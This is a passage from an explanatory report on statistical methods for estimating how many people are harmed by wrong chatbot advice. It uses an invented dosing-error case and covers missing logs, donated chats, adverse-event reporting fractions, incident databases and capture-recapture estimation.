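The first assumption alone narrows the range from a width of 24,000 to 8,000. In the last 30 days, 4,000 wrong answers survive and users deleted 4,000 conversations, so between 4,000 and 8,000 of the 20,000 answers were wrong. If the first 30 days were the same, the total is between 8,000 and 16,000. The investigator can partly check this assumption against the provider's release records. It is reasonable if the same model ran with the same instructions for all 60 days, but not if the provider changed the model on day 20.

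Dominitz and Manski call an assumption like the second one a bounded-variation assumption. It allows the missing records to differ from the surviving ones by up to a stated amount. The limit of 10 percentage points is hard to justify. For polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest follow-up studies of people who did not respond. A provider that still knew which accounts had asked about the medicine could similarly contact a random sample of people who had deleted their chats and ask what dose the chatbot gave. Some would not reply or would misremember, but even partial answers would be a better basis for the limit than choosing 10 points because it sounds cautious.

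Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that scientists who want people to trust their knowledge should also be honest about its limits. He criticises policy research for routinely making exact predictions, which often rest on unsupported assumptions. Even the low end of a range of 4,000 to 28,000 wrong answers would justify a warning, although a range that wide may not otherwise help a decision-maker.

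If someone must give a single figure, one option Dominitz and Manski describe is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. If larger errors are worse than smaller ones, and overestimates are as bad as underestimates of the same size, this means choosing the middle of the range. The middle is 16,000 without assumptions, which is 60% too high in the invented case, and 12,000 with the first assumption. Choosing it limits the worst possible error but doesn't make the figure likely to be right.

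### How many conversations to read

Someone has to read or grade the surviving conversations, and rare errors require a large sample. If an error occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If an error affects a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of not finding it in *n* conversations falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if nobody finds the error in *n* conversations, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 conversations without an error, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. An error that affects 1 in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of about 30,000.

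Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took methoxyflurane, a painkiller. If none of them developed liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

The result is an upper limit, and treating it as an estimate can make a rare problem look common when the sample is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators want drug companies to use the rule to describe how common a side effect is if it appeared only after approval. If the earlier trials had 300 patients, the limit would be 1 in 100, even if the side effect really occurred in 1 in 100,000.

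Finding no errors also proves little if the reviewers would have missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. If an AI grader catches only half of the wrong answers and flags none, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The sample must also be random. Thirty thousand conversations from 50 heavy users provide much less information than one conversation from each of 30,000 people.

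One observed case is not enough to measure how common an error is. A sample of 30,000 conversations would contain, on average, three cases of an error that occurs once in 10,000. If it contained exactly three, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000. To estimate the rate to within 20%, an investigator would need about 96 cases, which would require a sample of almost a million conversations.

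An investigator who suspects a particular fault can search for it. In the invented case, a quarter of the conversations about the medicine contain the wrong dose, so reading 11 of them at random would give a 95% chance of seeing the error. But a search for the medicine's name could miss users who misspelled it or described it as "the small white tablets", so the investigator should also sample the remaining conversations. Suppose there are 3 million other surviving health conversations, and a random 3,000 of them contain no wrong dose. The upper limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows for up to 3,000 wrong answers that the search missed, on top of the 4,000 it found.

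### Exported and donated conversations

If the provider won't share its logs, investigators can ask users for theirs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) asked people to obtain their ChatGPT histories through their right of access under European data protection law and donate them. The files included the questions, the answers, their times and the model that responded, which is enough to judge many of the answers. The study also surveyed the donors, and an investigator could use a similar survey to ask what people did after getting the answers.

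An export can't recover logs that the provider has already deleted. People who suspect that a chatbot harmed them also have much more reason to request one than people who never noticed a mistake, and people who died can't request one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used chat histories from 19 people who believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, some of them reached through a support organisation called the Human Line Project. The study excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. Because the logs were chosen for showing the problem, they can help explain how such conversations develop, but not how common they are.

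Paying ordinary users to donate their chats weakens the link between donating and harm but doesn't remove it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 237 of them donated their chats. Donors tended to have lower well-being than non-donors and to reveal more about themselves to chatbots. If unhappier users are more likely to come to harm, the donated chats would overstate the risk. Distressed users deleting their chats would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

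Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results with a selection model, which is meant to estimate how the decision to donate relates to the outcome. Dominitz and Manski warn that economists have increasingly questioned the assumptions behind such models. The adjusted results may be better than the raw ones, but Zhang and colleagues can't establish that without information from people who did not donate.

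Some people agree to donate their data but don't complete the donation. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study of four social media platforms in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of the other three. An investigator who used donated logs to compare chatbots could therefore mistake a difference between donors for a difference between products.

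The most reassuring evidence about who donates comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories for records of their paid work on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The 425 who agreed had used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who declined. But this comparison leaves out everyone who refused to donate a chat history, and people who use ChatGPT equally often may still be harmed by it at different rates.

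The study also shows why it helps to link chats to a separate record of what people did. Sehgal and colleagues matched the times of chats and work, and found that 68% of 408 weekly ChatGPT users had used it to help with at least one Prolific study. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI in this way. The groups differ, since only about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. Mistakes by the AI model that classified the chats could also add up over an average of more than 1,700 pieces of work per person. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that surveys can miss a lot of behaviour that appears in logs. With users' consent, an investigator could match exported health conversations to pharmacy or hospital records in the same way.

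A few people can dominate donated data. Of the 408 workers, 21 produced 64% of the pieces of work done with ChatGPT's help. If wrong advice is similarly concentrated, an estimate could change greatly depending on whether a few people agree to take part.

Even with a complete history for each donor, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could reassess answers using earlier chats only when those chats contained relevant facts about the user, which was true of 5,657 of their 15,555 health conversations. These conversations were already riskier than average. In India, 29.3% of them contained a high-risk answer before the researchers added the earlier facts, compared with 21.5% of all health conversations there.

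Existing collections are probably too small to study an error as specific as the invented one. If the chatbot had 40 million users, one in a thousand would have asked about the medicine, and a random group of 1,252 donors would include about one of them. An investigator would have to recruit people who take the medicine, for example through pharmacies, and ask all of them for their chat histories, whether or not they think anything went wrong.

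### Shared links, court records and provider counts

Some users publish conversations through a chatbot's sharing feature. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of these public links, acknowledges that users probably share the conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. They are unlikely to publish a question about an embarrassing illness, but they may share dangerous answers as a warning. A rate estimated from public links could therefore be too high or too low, and the direction is hard to predict.

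When a court makes a company produce conversations, the sample depends on what the lawyers requested and what the company kept. The random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case doesn't rely on users volunteering their conversations, but it still leaves out anything deleted before the court's order. Conversations that plaintiffs quote in their lawsuits are much less representative, because a lawyer chose each one to support a claim.

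Providers can also analyse their own logs and publish only totals, as Anthropic did in its studies of Claude. Users don't have to volunteer, so the totals can include people who would never donate a chat. But conversations that users delete are still missing, and the provider decides what to count, how to define an error and whether to publish the result. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that platform operators publish only aggregate analyses, without users' demographics, so outsiders can't use them to check whether donors resemble other users of the same age or sex.

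Even a provider that won't release any conversations could publish the figures needed for weighting. For each medicine, it could report how many people asked, broken down by date, model version, age group and country, with a separate count of those whose conversations no longer exist. It would have to merge small groups, since their counts might identify people. An investigator could then weight donated chats to match everyone who asked, and calculate how wide the range would be without assumptions.

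## Incident reports and the harm that is never reported

When nobody can read the conversations, an investigator may still have reports from people who were harmed or from their doctors. The invented case has 9 such reports. Drug regulators have used similar reports for decades, because the trials companies run before approval are usually too small to reveal rare side effects.

In the United States, doctors, patients and carers can voluntarily report suspected harm from a medicine or device through MedWatch. Device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries. Under the rules in the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, hospitals and nursing homes have similar duties, but doctors' offices do not. More than 95% of device reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

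Drug reports used to go into FAERS (the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System) and device reports into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), and most published research uses these names. According to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the FDA launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), on 11 March 2026. AEMS replaced FAERS first, and the FDA planned to add MAUDE by the end of May. Before the change, the agency processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases.

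Those 6 million reports can't be read as a count of injured people, because a report records a suspicion and one event can produce several records. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the device data will contain four records of it.

Other errors make the count too low. Some manufacturers file summary reports that each cover many events. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in which 11% of these summaries were wrongly marked as covering only one event, leaving nearly 12,000 events out of the count. Manufacturers also file some reports late. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for high-risk devices and 6.9% of those for low-risk devices were late, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent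 early detection of patient safety concerns*.

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using device reports to calculate rates of harm, track them over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, and the reports don't show how often people used each device.

### From 9 reports to 150 people

An investigator who knew the reporting fraction, the share of real cases that reach a given system, could estimate the total by division:

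cases = reports / reporting fraction.

In the invented case, 9 / 0.06 = 150.

Researchers measure the reporting fraction for drugs by looking intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then checking how many of those reached the official system. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share that went unreported was 94%, which gives a reporting fraction of 6%. The middle half of the reporting fractions ranged from 2% to 18%.

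| Reporting fraction | Position among the studies | People harmed, estimated from 9 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Lower quartile | 450 |
| 6% | Median | 150 |
| 18% | Upper quartile | 50 |

About a quarter of the results lay below 2% and another quarter above 18%, so 50 to 450 is much narrower than a 95% range. If the logarithms of the fractions follow a bell curve, the limits of a rough 95% range would be a factor of about 24 from the median, because both quartiles are a factor of 3 from it. The upper limit would be about 3,600 people, more than the 3,000 who acted on the advice, and the lower limit would be the 9 people already known. This range would be too wide to allow an estimate under the rule that Mengesha and colleagues use.

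Even if the reporting fraction were known exactly, the estimate would have some chance error because 9 reports is a small number. If the fraction were exactly 6%, 9 reports would still be compatible with about 70 to 285 cases.

The fraction of cases that get reported can vary widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. It also cites a study at one Australian centre, where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Nine reports would imply 225 cases at the Canadian rate and about 13 at the Australian rate.

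A more recent review, *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023), does not narrow the range. It repeats an estimate of 6% to 10%, but the 65 studies it reviewed examined why professionals don't report reactions, rather than how often.

### What changes the fraction

Doctors are more likely to report a reaction that is both serious and new. Martin, Kapoor and colleagues (1998), in *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed (“black triangle”) drugs*, asked English family doctors about patients taking ten new drugs. The doctors listed 3,045 suspected reactions and said they had reported 275 of them, or 9%. They said they had reported 32.1% of the serious reactions not mentioned in the product information, 10.9% of the serious reactions mentioned there, and 6.5% of the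 minor reactions mentioned there.

Novelty therefore seems to have mattered more than severity, although only 64 serious reactions were of a known kind. A serious fall after too much of a familiar medicine would probably belong with those 64. Using the fraction of them that was reported, an investigator would estimate from 9 reports that 82 people were harmed. The fraction for serious, unfamiliar reactions would give an estimate of 28.

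The effect of severity on reporting varies by setting. In the general practice studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall but 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

Before anyone can report a case, someone has to suspect what caused it. The reporting fraction is really a product of two shares:

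reporting fraction = share of cases that someone suspects × share of suspected cases that someone reports.

The invented 6% could arise, for example, if people recognised 15% of cases and reported 40% of those. Martin and colleagues measured only the share of recognised cases that were reported, because they asked about reactions the doctors already suspected. Failure to recognise cases can be the larger obstacle. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 43 of the 55 professionals who had never reported a reaction said they would have done so if they had noticed one. Some of them had presumably seen reactions without recognising them.

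Doubt also discourages people who do suspect a link from reporting it. In 29 of the 65 studies that García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed, professionals lacked confidence or feared looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion. In 22, they thought it was almost impossible to be sure that a particular drug was responsible. A doctor would probably feel both kinds of doubt more strongly about a chatbot conversation they had never seen.

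Publicity can change the number of reports without any change in harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to measure AI incidents for insurers, notes that people report more incidents when AI gets more attention, and that coverage may fall as AI becomes routine. Suppose the provider of the invented chatbot corrects most of the wrong answers, and over the next 60 days the number of people harmed falls from 150 to 50. If news of the error raises the reporting fraction from 6% to 24%, reports will rise from 9 to 12, and the correction will seem to have failed to anyone who looks only at the reports.

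Lawsuits could raise or lower the fraction of harm that is reported. People who hope for compensation have a reason to report harm, but doctors in 19 of the 65 studies worried that a report might involve them in a lawsuit. Compulsory reporting doesn't solve the problem by itself. Swiss law requires health professionals to report side effects, yet Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler (2026), in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists*, describe under-reporting there as a continuing problem.

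### Why a drug's fraction does not fit a chatbot

A doctor who prescribes a medicine knows that the patient is probably taking it and has an established place to report suspected side effects. But a doctor treating a fall usually doesn't know whether the patient asked a chatbot how much medicine to take. Even a careful doctor who learns that the patient took four tablets instead of two may not ask where the number came from.

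That doctor might still report the overdose to FAERS, which the FDA says contains reports of medication errors as well as side effects. But the report would name the medicine, so the drug regulator could have a record of the fall that nobody searching for harm from chatbots would find.

People probably report a smaller fraction of injuries from chatbot advice than from drugs. If they reported only 1%, 9 reports would mean 900 injured people, but an investigator who used the 6% figure would estimate only 150. After heavy publicity, people could report more than 6%, which would make the estimate too high. Each reporting system also needs its own fraction, because a user who complains to the provider may never contact a regulator or a journalist.

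### Finding pairings that people report unusually often

Drug regulators can learn from reports even when they don't know the reporting fraction. They use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio.

Suppose a regulator has 2,000 reports of harm from AI advice, including the 9 falls in the invented case:

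| | Reports of falls | Reports of other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Invented chatbot | 9 | 41 |
| All other chatbots | 50 | 1,900 |

Among reports about the invented chatbot, the odds that a report concerns a fall are 9/41. For the other chatbots they are 50/1,900. The reporting odds ratio divides the first by the second:

(9 × 1,900) / (41 × 50) = 8.3.

The 95% interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is the square root of the sum of one over each cell:

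√(1/9 + 1/41 + 1/50 + 1/1,900) = 0.395.

Multiplying this by 1.96 and reversing the logarithm gives a factor of 2.2, so the interval runs from about 3.8 to 18. Because the whole interval is well above 1, falls make up a larger share of this chatbot's reports than chance would easily explain. Someone should read the 9 reports to find out what the chatbot told people.

The ratio doesn't show how many people fell, because it would be 8.3 whether the 9 reports came from 9 falls or 9,000. It also doesn't show that the chatbot's users fall more often than other people, because the table contains only reports and doesn't count users who weren't harmed.

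Changes in reporting can also change the ratio when the number of falls stays the same. If 400 more people reported bad legal advice from the same chatbot, the lower left number in the calculation would rise from 41 to 441, and the ratio would drop to 0.78, so the falls would no longer stand out. If a news story led 30 people to report falls instead of 9, and the other reports stayed at 41, the ratio would rise to 28.

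Disproportionality analysis is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate first. In a parliamentary answer about drug reports, the UK government said that under-reporting did not necessarily stop a monitoring system from identifying new hazards (Hansard, 2004). A regulator may notice a problem from a handful of unusual reports, but can't tell from them how large it is.

### How AI incident databases collect cases

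No public database for AI advice resembles FAERS. The closest equivalents collect AI incidents of every kind, from car crashes to fake videos, mostly from news reports.

The AI Incident Database began as an attempt to copy aviation, where shared records of accidents have helped make flying safer. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), anyone can submit a news article or other public report through a web form. Editors review the submissions and group reports about the same event into one incident. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents supported by 4,743 reports, with up to 58 reports for one incident.

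An incident can be an alleged harm or a near miss, and contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred, so the number of entries is not a lower bound on the number of people harmed. Most contributors have submitted only one report, but a handful have submitted hundreds, and the most active are current or former editors. The number of reports in a given month may therefore depend partly on how much time a few people had.

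The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also gathers news reports, but it selects them differently and counts hazards (potential dangers) as well as incidents. The choice of database can affect a count considerably. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied incidents involving children, taking 1,143 cases from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These figures exclude duplicates, so the databases' original counts may have been closer.

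Journalists choose stories that will interest readers. Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that large AI companies from English-speaking countries are overrepresented. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of firms registered with the US securities regulator, except Google's owner, Alphabet. This might be because OpenAI's products are unusually harmful, but they also have many users and get a lot of press attention.

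Providers could compile much better records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents involving their own systems. But a company's count depends on how hard it looks for incidents. If the invented provider hired more people to search for dosing errors, it would record more of them even if the chatbot had improved.

### A comparison with self-driving cars

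Researchers can check one of these databases against a much fuller record in California, where every company testing self-driving cars on public roads must report each collision within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

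The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two counts hardly rose and fell together, so an investigator could not correct for the difference in size by multiplying the smaller count by a constant. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 means the two series move together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship, so one series accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting one series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to only 0.199.

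Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", separately for each source, based on the level and trend of incidents. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That is 0.06 on the scale used earlier for graders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper reports comparing 85 months, but the dates cover only 74, so the exact percentages may need correcting.

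The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI Incident Database, which was never meant to list every minor collision, whereas California's rules cover them all. The database could miss most collisions and still include nearly all the deaths. It also covers incidents outside California. The results show that its monthly count is a poor guide to the number of collisions, but they don't show that it misses the most serious ones.

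Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn from the individual entries in the database. Using these and their own knowledge, they identified when the companies Waymo and Cruise began to affect the risk in California and when Cruise left. Their argument is plausible, but they did this themselves after analysing the official figures, so it doesn't show how well an independent panel would do without those figures.

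Harm from bad advice should be even harder to count than collisions, because it happens away from the system and may leave no evidence that a chatbot was involved. A month without an entry is therefore very weak evidence that chatbots did no harm that month. In the car comparison, the database listed no incidents in 54% of months, although California received at least one collision report every month.

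Reports can also arrive late. The self-driving incidents in the database were reported an average of 170 days after they happened. With the same delay, many reports of the 60-day dosing error would arrive months after the provider had corrected it, and someone counting by report date might attribute them to the corrected version.

### Asking people instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance means asking everyone in a defined group, at intervals, what has happened to them. Martin and colleagues used a version of this. A government authority identified every patient in England who had received one of the new drugs, and researchers sent forms to the prescribing doctors. The researchers knew how many patients they were asking about, so they had a denominator. They also asked about medical events in general, so a doctor could mention one without suspecting the drug.

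In the invented case, the questions should likewise be about falls and tablets instead of chatbots, so that people who blamed their fall on a loose rug are also included.

How well this works depends on who is in the group. Suppose the provider still knows which 10,000 people received the wrong dose, and 2,000 of them, chosen at random, agree to answer questions for 60 days. At the background rate of 1%, the investigator would expect 20 serious falls and would find about 50. The 30 extra falls, multiplied by 5, give an estimate of 150 people harmed, plus or minus about 70. This estimate is far better than one made by dividing 9 reports by an uncertain fraction.

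If the provider knows only who asked about the medicine, 2,000 of those 40,000 people would report about 28 falls, compared with the 20 the investigator expected. The estimate would still average about 150, but with a margin of more than 200 either way, so the investigator could not rule out that the advice had harmed nobody.

Like general polls and donated chats, a panel of ordinary chatbot users would be even less useful, because it would probably include no one harmed by the wrong dose. Even with 10,000 people drawn from 40 million users, the chance of including anyone harmed would be only about 4%.

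People who don't answer can also distort the result. Suppose the investigator invites 2,000 people who received the wrong dose. Of those who did not fall, 60% reply, but only 40% of those who fell do, because some of them are in hospital or have died. The replies would include 20 falls among 1,190 people, or 1.7%. After subtracting the background rate, the investigator would estimate that about 68 of the 10,000 people were harmed, less than half the true number. Asking relatives, or checking hospital records with permission, would help.

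Unlike survey responses, voluntary reports can come from anyone, at any time, about a danger that no researcher thought to ask about. In the invented case, the provider might first learn of the wrong dose from such a report. Active surveillance can then show how common the harm is, provided it starts before the provider deletes the list of people to ask.

Surveillance of one group can also be used to estimate the reporting fraction for everyone else. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions found by active surveillance per 10,000 daily doses used. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be

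reporting fraction = reports per 10,000 people given the advice / harms found per 10,000 people surveyed.

With complete information, the invented case gives 9/150, or 6%. To measure that fraction to within 1.5 percentage points, researchers would need to find about 960 harmed people and learn how many had reported the harm, but the dosing error harmed only 150. They would have to combine many separate errors, as Martin and colleagues combined ten drugs, and the average might not fit a later error that was more serious or received more publicity.

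## Capture-recapture: estimating unlisted cases from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two or more lists of cases to estimate how many cases are on none of them. Unlike dividing the number of reports by a reporting fraction, it doesn't require anyone to have measured that fraction.

Capture-recapture is usually explained with fish. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, a report for the UK Home Office, describes catching 100 fish from a pond, marking them and putting them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish caught have a mark, the second catch contained a fifth of the marked fish. It probably contained about a fifth of all the fish too, so the pond holds about 500. John Graunt estimated London's population in a similar way in the early 1660s, before capture-recapture was used in fisheries.

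### The two-list estimate

When the method is applied to people, it uses lists instead of catches. Suppose that of the 150 people harmed in the invented case, 30 are in a poison centre's records, 40 are in hospital records, and 8 are in both. Staff never sent most of these patient records to a reporting system, which is why they can outnumber the 9 reports.

The hospitals treated 8 of the poison centre's 30 patients, or 27%. If they also treated 27% of everyone harmed, their 40 patients imply a total of 150. In general, if list B contains the same share of the people on list A as of all *N* cases, then both/A = B/*N*, and so

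*N* = (A × B) / both = (30 × 40) / 8 = 150.

| | On the hospital list | Not on the hospital list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the poison centre's list | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Not on the poison centre's list | 32 | 88 (estimated) | 120 |
| Total | 40 | 110 | 150 |

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap of 8 people. An overlap of 6 would give 200, and an overlap of 10 would give 120. Small overlaps raise the estimate more than large ones lower it, so the formula overestimates on average when the numbers are small. Over many random draws of these two lists, the estimates would average more than 160.

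A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects this:

*N* = (A + 1)(B + 1) / (both + 1) − 1 = (31 × 41) / 9 − 1 ≈ 140.

Chapman's figure is further from the truth here only because the overlap happens to be exactly what one would expect by chance. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which uses his formula to estimate how many hepatitis cases went unreported, gives the 95% interval as

*N* ± 1.96 × √[(A + 1)(B + 1)(A − both)(B − both) / ((both + 1)²(both + 2))].

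For the invented case this is 140 plus or minus 65, or 75 to 205. The real uncertainty is lopsided, since an overlap of 4 would give an estimate of 300 and an overlap of 12 would give 100. *Estimating the Undetected Burden of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations in Adults* uses a transformed logit interval instead because its samples were small. For the invented case, that interval is 97 to 270. Both intervals cover only chance error and assume that the conditions below hold.

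### What the formula assumes

Everyone on the lists must be a real case, and both lists must define a case the same way. Suppose the hospitals also listed 10 people whose falls had nothing to do with the chatbot, and none of them were on the poison centre's list. The formula would give 30 × 50 / 8 ≈ 188, which is too high.

The population must be closed, meaning nobody joins or leaves it while the lists are compiled. The lists should also cover the same place and period. If the hospitals kept records for the first 40 days and the poison centre for the last 40, only people harmed in the middle 20 days could be on both. If the harm were spread evenly over the 60 days, the overlap would be too small and the formula's estimate would be too high, at about 200.

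The investigator must also match the records correctly, which is harder when names are misspelled or birth dates are missing. Failing to recognise that two records belong to the same person makes the estimate too high, while merging two different people makes it too low. Two missed matches would raise the estimate from 150 to 200, and two false matches would lower it from 150 to 120.

Everyone should have the same chance of being on a given list. In practice, badly hurt people are more likely to go to hospital and also more likely to have someone call the poison centre. In this version of the invented case, the lists are the same length as before, but the chances differ:

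| | Badly hurt | Less badly hurt | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| On the poison centre's list | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| On the hospital list | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| On both | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Two-list estimate | 50 | 100 | 92 |

The formula is right for each group separately, but its estimate for everyone together is much too low. In *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Binette and Steorts (2021) show that a two-list estimate is always too low when the people most likely to be on one list are also the most likely to be on the other. In one of their examples, a fifth of the population appears on at least one list, and the estimate is five-ninths of the true total. If people who call a poison centre tend to stay away from hospitals, the estimate is too high instead. There is no such error if at least one of the lists is equally likely to include each person.

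Estimating each group separately and adding the results solves the problem, but only if the records show who belongs to which group. The software package *drpop* (2021) uses a more general version of this approach, which assumes that two lists are independent among people who share recorded characteristics, such as age.

People who have no chance of being on either list are a harder problem, because the formula leaves them out. One example is someone who dies at home when nobody connects the death with the medicine.

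### When one list feeds another

The final assumption is that the lists are independent, so being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. List dependence is any violation of this. Suppose the hospitals call the poison centre for advice about some of their patients, so that 16 people are on both lists instead of 8. The lists still contain 30 and 40 people, and the truth is still 150, but the formula gives

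(30 × 40) / 16 = 75.

If the poison centre instead reassured callers who would otherwise have gone to hospital, the overlap might fall to 4 and the estimate would rise to 300.

The investigator can include the dependence in the formula:

unlisted = *k* × (only A × only B) / both.

Here *k* is the odds ratio between the lists, meaning the odds of being on list A for people on list B, divided by the odds of being on list A for people not on list B. It is 1 if the lists are independent, above 1 if people on one list are more likely to be on the other, and below 1 if they are less likely.

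With an overlap of 16, there are 14 people only on the poison centre's list and 24 only on the hospital list. If *k* is 1, the formula gives 1 × 14 × 24 / 16 = 21 unlisted people. In reality there are 96, which means *k* is 96/21, or about 4.6. But the investigator can't calculate *k* without knowing the number of unlisted people, which is what they are trying to estimate. Each row below fits the two lists perfectly:

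| Assumed *k* | Unlisted people | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 75 |
| 2 | 42 | 96 |
| 4.6 | 96 | 150 |
| 10 | 210 | 264 |

To choose between the rows, the investigator needs outside knowledge, such as how often hospitals call the poison centre, because more data of the same kind would not help. The investigator should also publish a range of totals for plausible values of *k*.

A *k* of 4.6 is plausible. Silverman estimated the number of potential victims of modern slavery in the UK from five lists. In his model, being known to a local authority multiplied a person's odds of being known to a charity or other non-governmental organisation by 4.6, possibly because these bodies refer people to each other. Being reported by the public reduced those odds by about 95%.

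### What a third list adds

Silverman could estimate those figures because he had more than two lists. Suppose family doctors also have a list, which includes half of the people harmed and is independent of the other two:

| | On both other lists | Only the poison centre's | Only the hospitals' | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the doctors' list | 8 | 7 | 12 | 48 |
| Not on the doctors' list | 8 | 7 | 12 | ? |

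All four numbers in the top row are known, so the investigator can calculate *k* for the people on the doctors' list as (8 × 48) / (7 × 12) = 4.6. The hospital and poison centre lists are therefore far from independent. If *k* is the same for people not on the doctors' list, the missing number is 4.6 × 7 × 12 / 8 = 48. Adding the 102 people on at least one list gives the correct total of 150.

Statisticians usually do this with a log-linear model, which the statistician Stephen Fienberg introduced for this purpose in 1972. The logarithm of each expected count is a sum of terms:

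ln(count) = constant + *a* + *b* + *c* + *ab* + *ac* + *bc* + *abc*.

A term applies only to people who are on every list it includes. The single-letter terms account for the length of each list, and the two-letter terms account for dependence between two lists. The three-letter term *abc* lets the dependence between two lists differ according to whether people are on the third.

The investigator can test whether the model needs the pairs by comparing the counts with what the model predicts without them. If the hospital and poison centre lists were independent among the 75 people on the doctors' list, about 4 of those people should be on both other lists, but 8 are. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* used a model with such pairs to estimate how many cases of a bacterial disease were missing from all three of its sources.

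The triple term can't be tested in this way. The model has eight terms, but three lists provide only seven counts, because nobody can count the people on no list. Analysts therefore set the triple term to zero, which means assuming that *k* is the same on and off the third list. This may be wrong, since hospitals might call the poison centre mostly about patients whose own doctors don't know what they are taking. If *k* were twice as high for people not on the doctors' list, the seven known counts would be the same, but there would be 96 unlisted people and a total of 198.

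A fourth list lets analysts estimate the triple terms but adds a quadruple term, which they must set to zero in turn. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, call this an identifying assumption, which connects the people on the lists to those on none and cannot be tested. With four lists, the assumption is that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and few people could judge whether that is true of real hospitals and poison centres.

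*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two main ways to handle dependence between lists. Analysts can record as many characteristics of each person as possible and assume that the lists are independent among people who share them, or they can collect many lists and assume that the highest-order interaction between the lists is zero. The second assumption is less strict but harder to interpret. Some analysts instead assume that the population consists of hidden groups and that the lists are independent within each group. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, this method is guaranteed to approach the true total as the data grow only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups.

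They conclude that an analyst who can't justify any identifying assumption should not publish an estimate. Models with different assumptions can fit the same lists equally well and give very different totals.

### A lower bound from repeat reports

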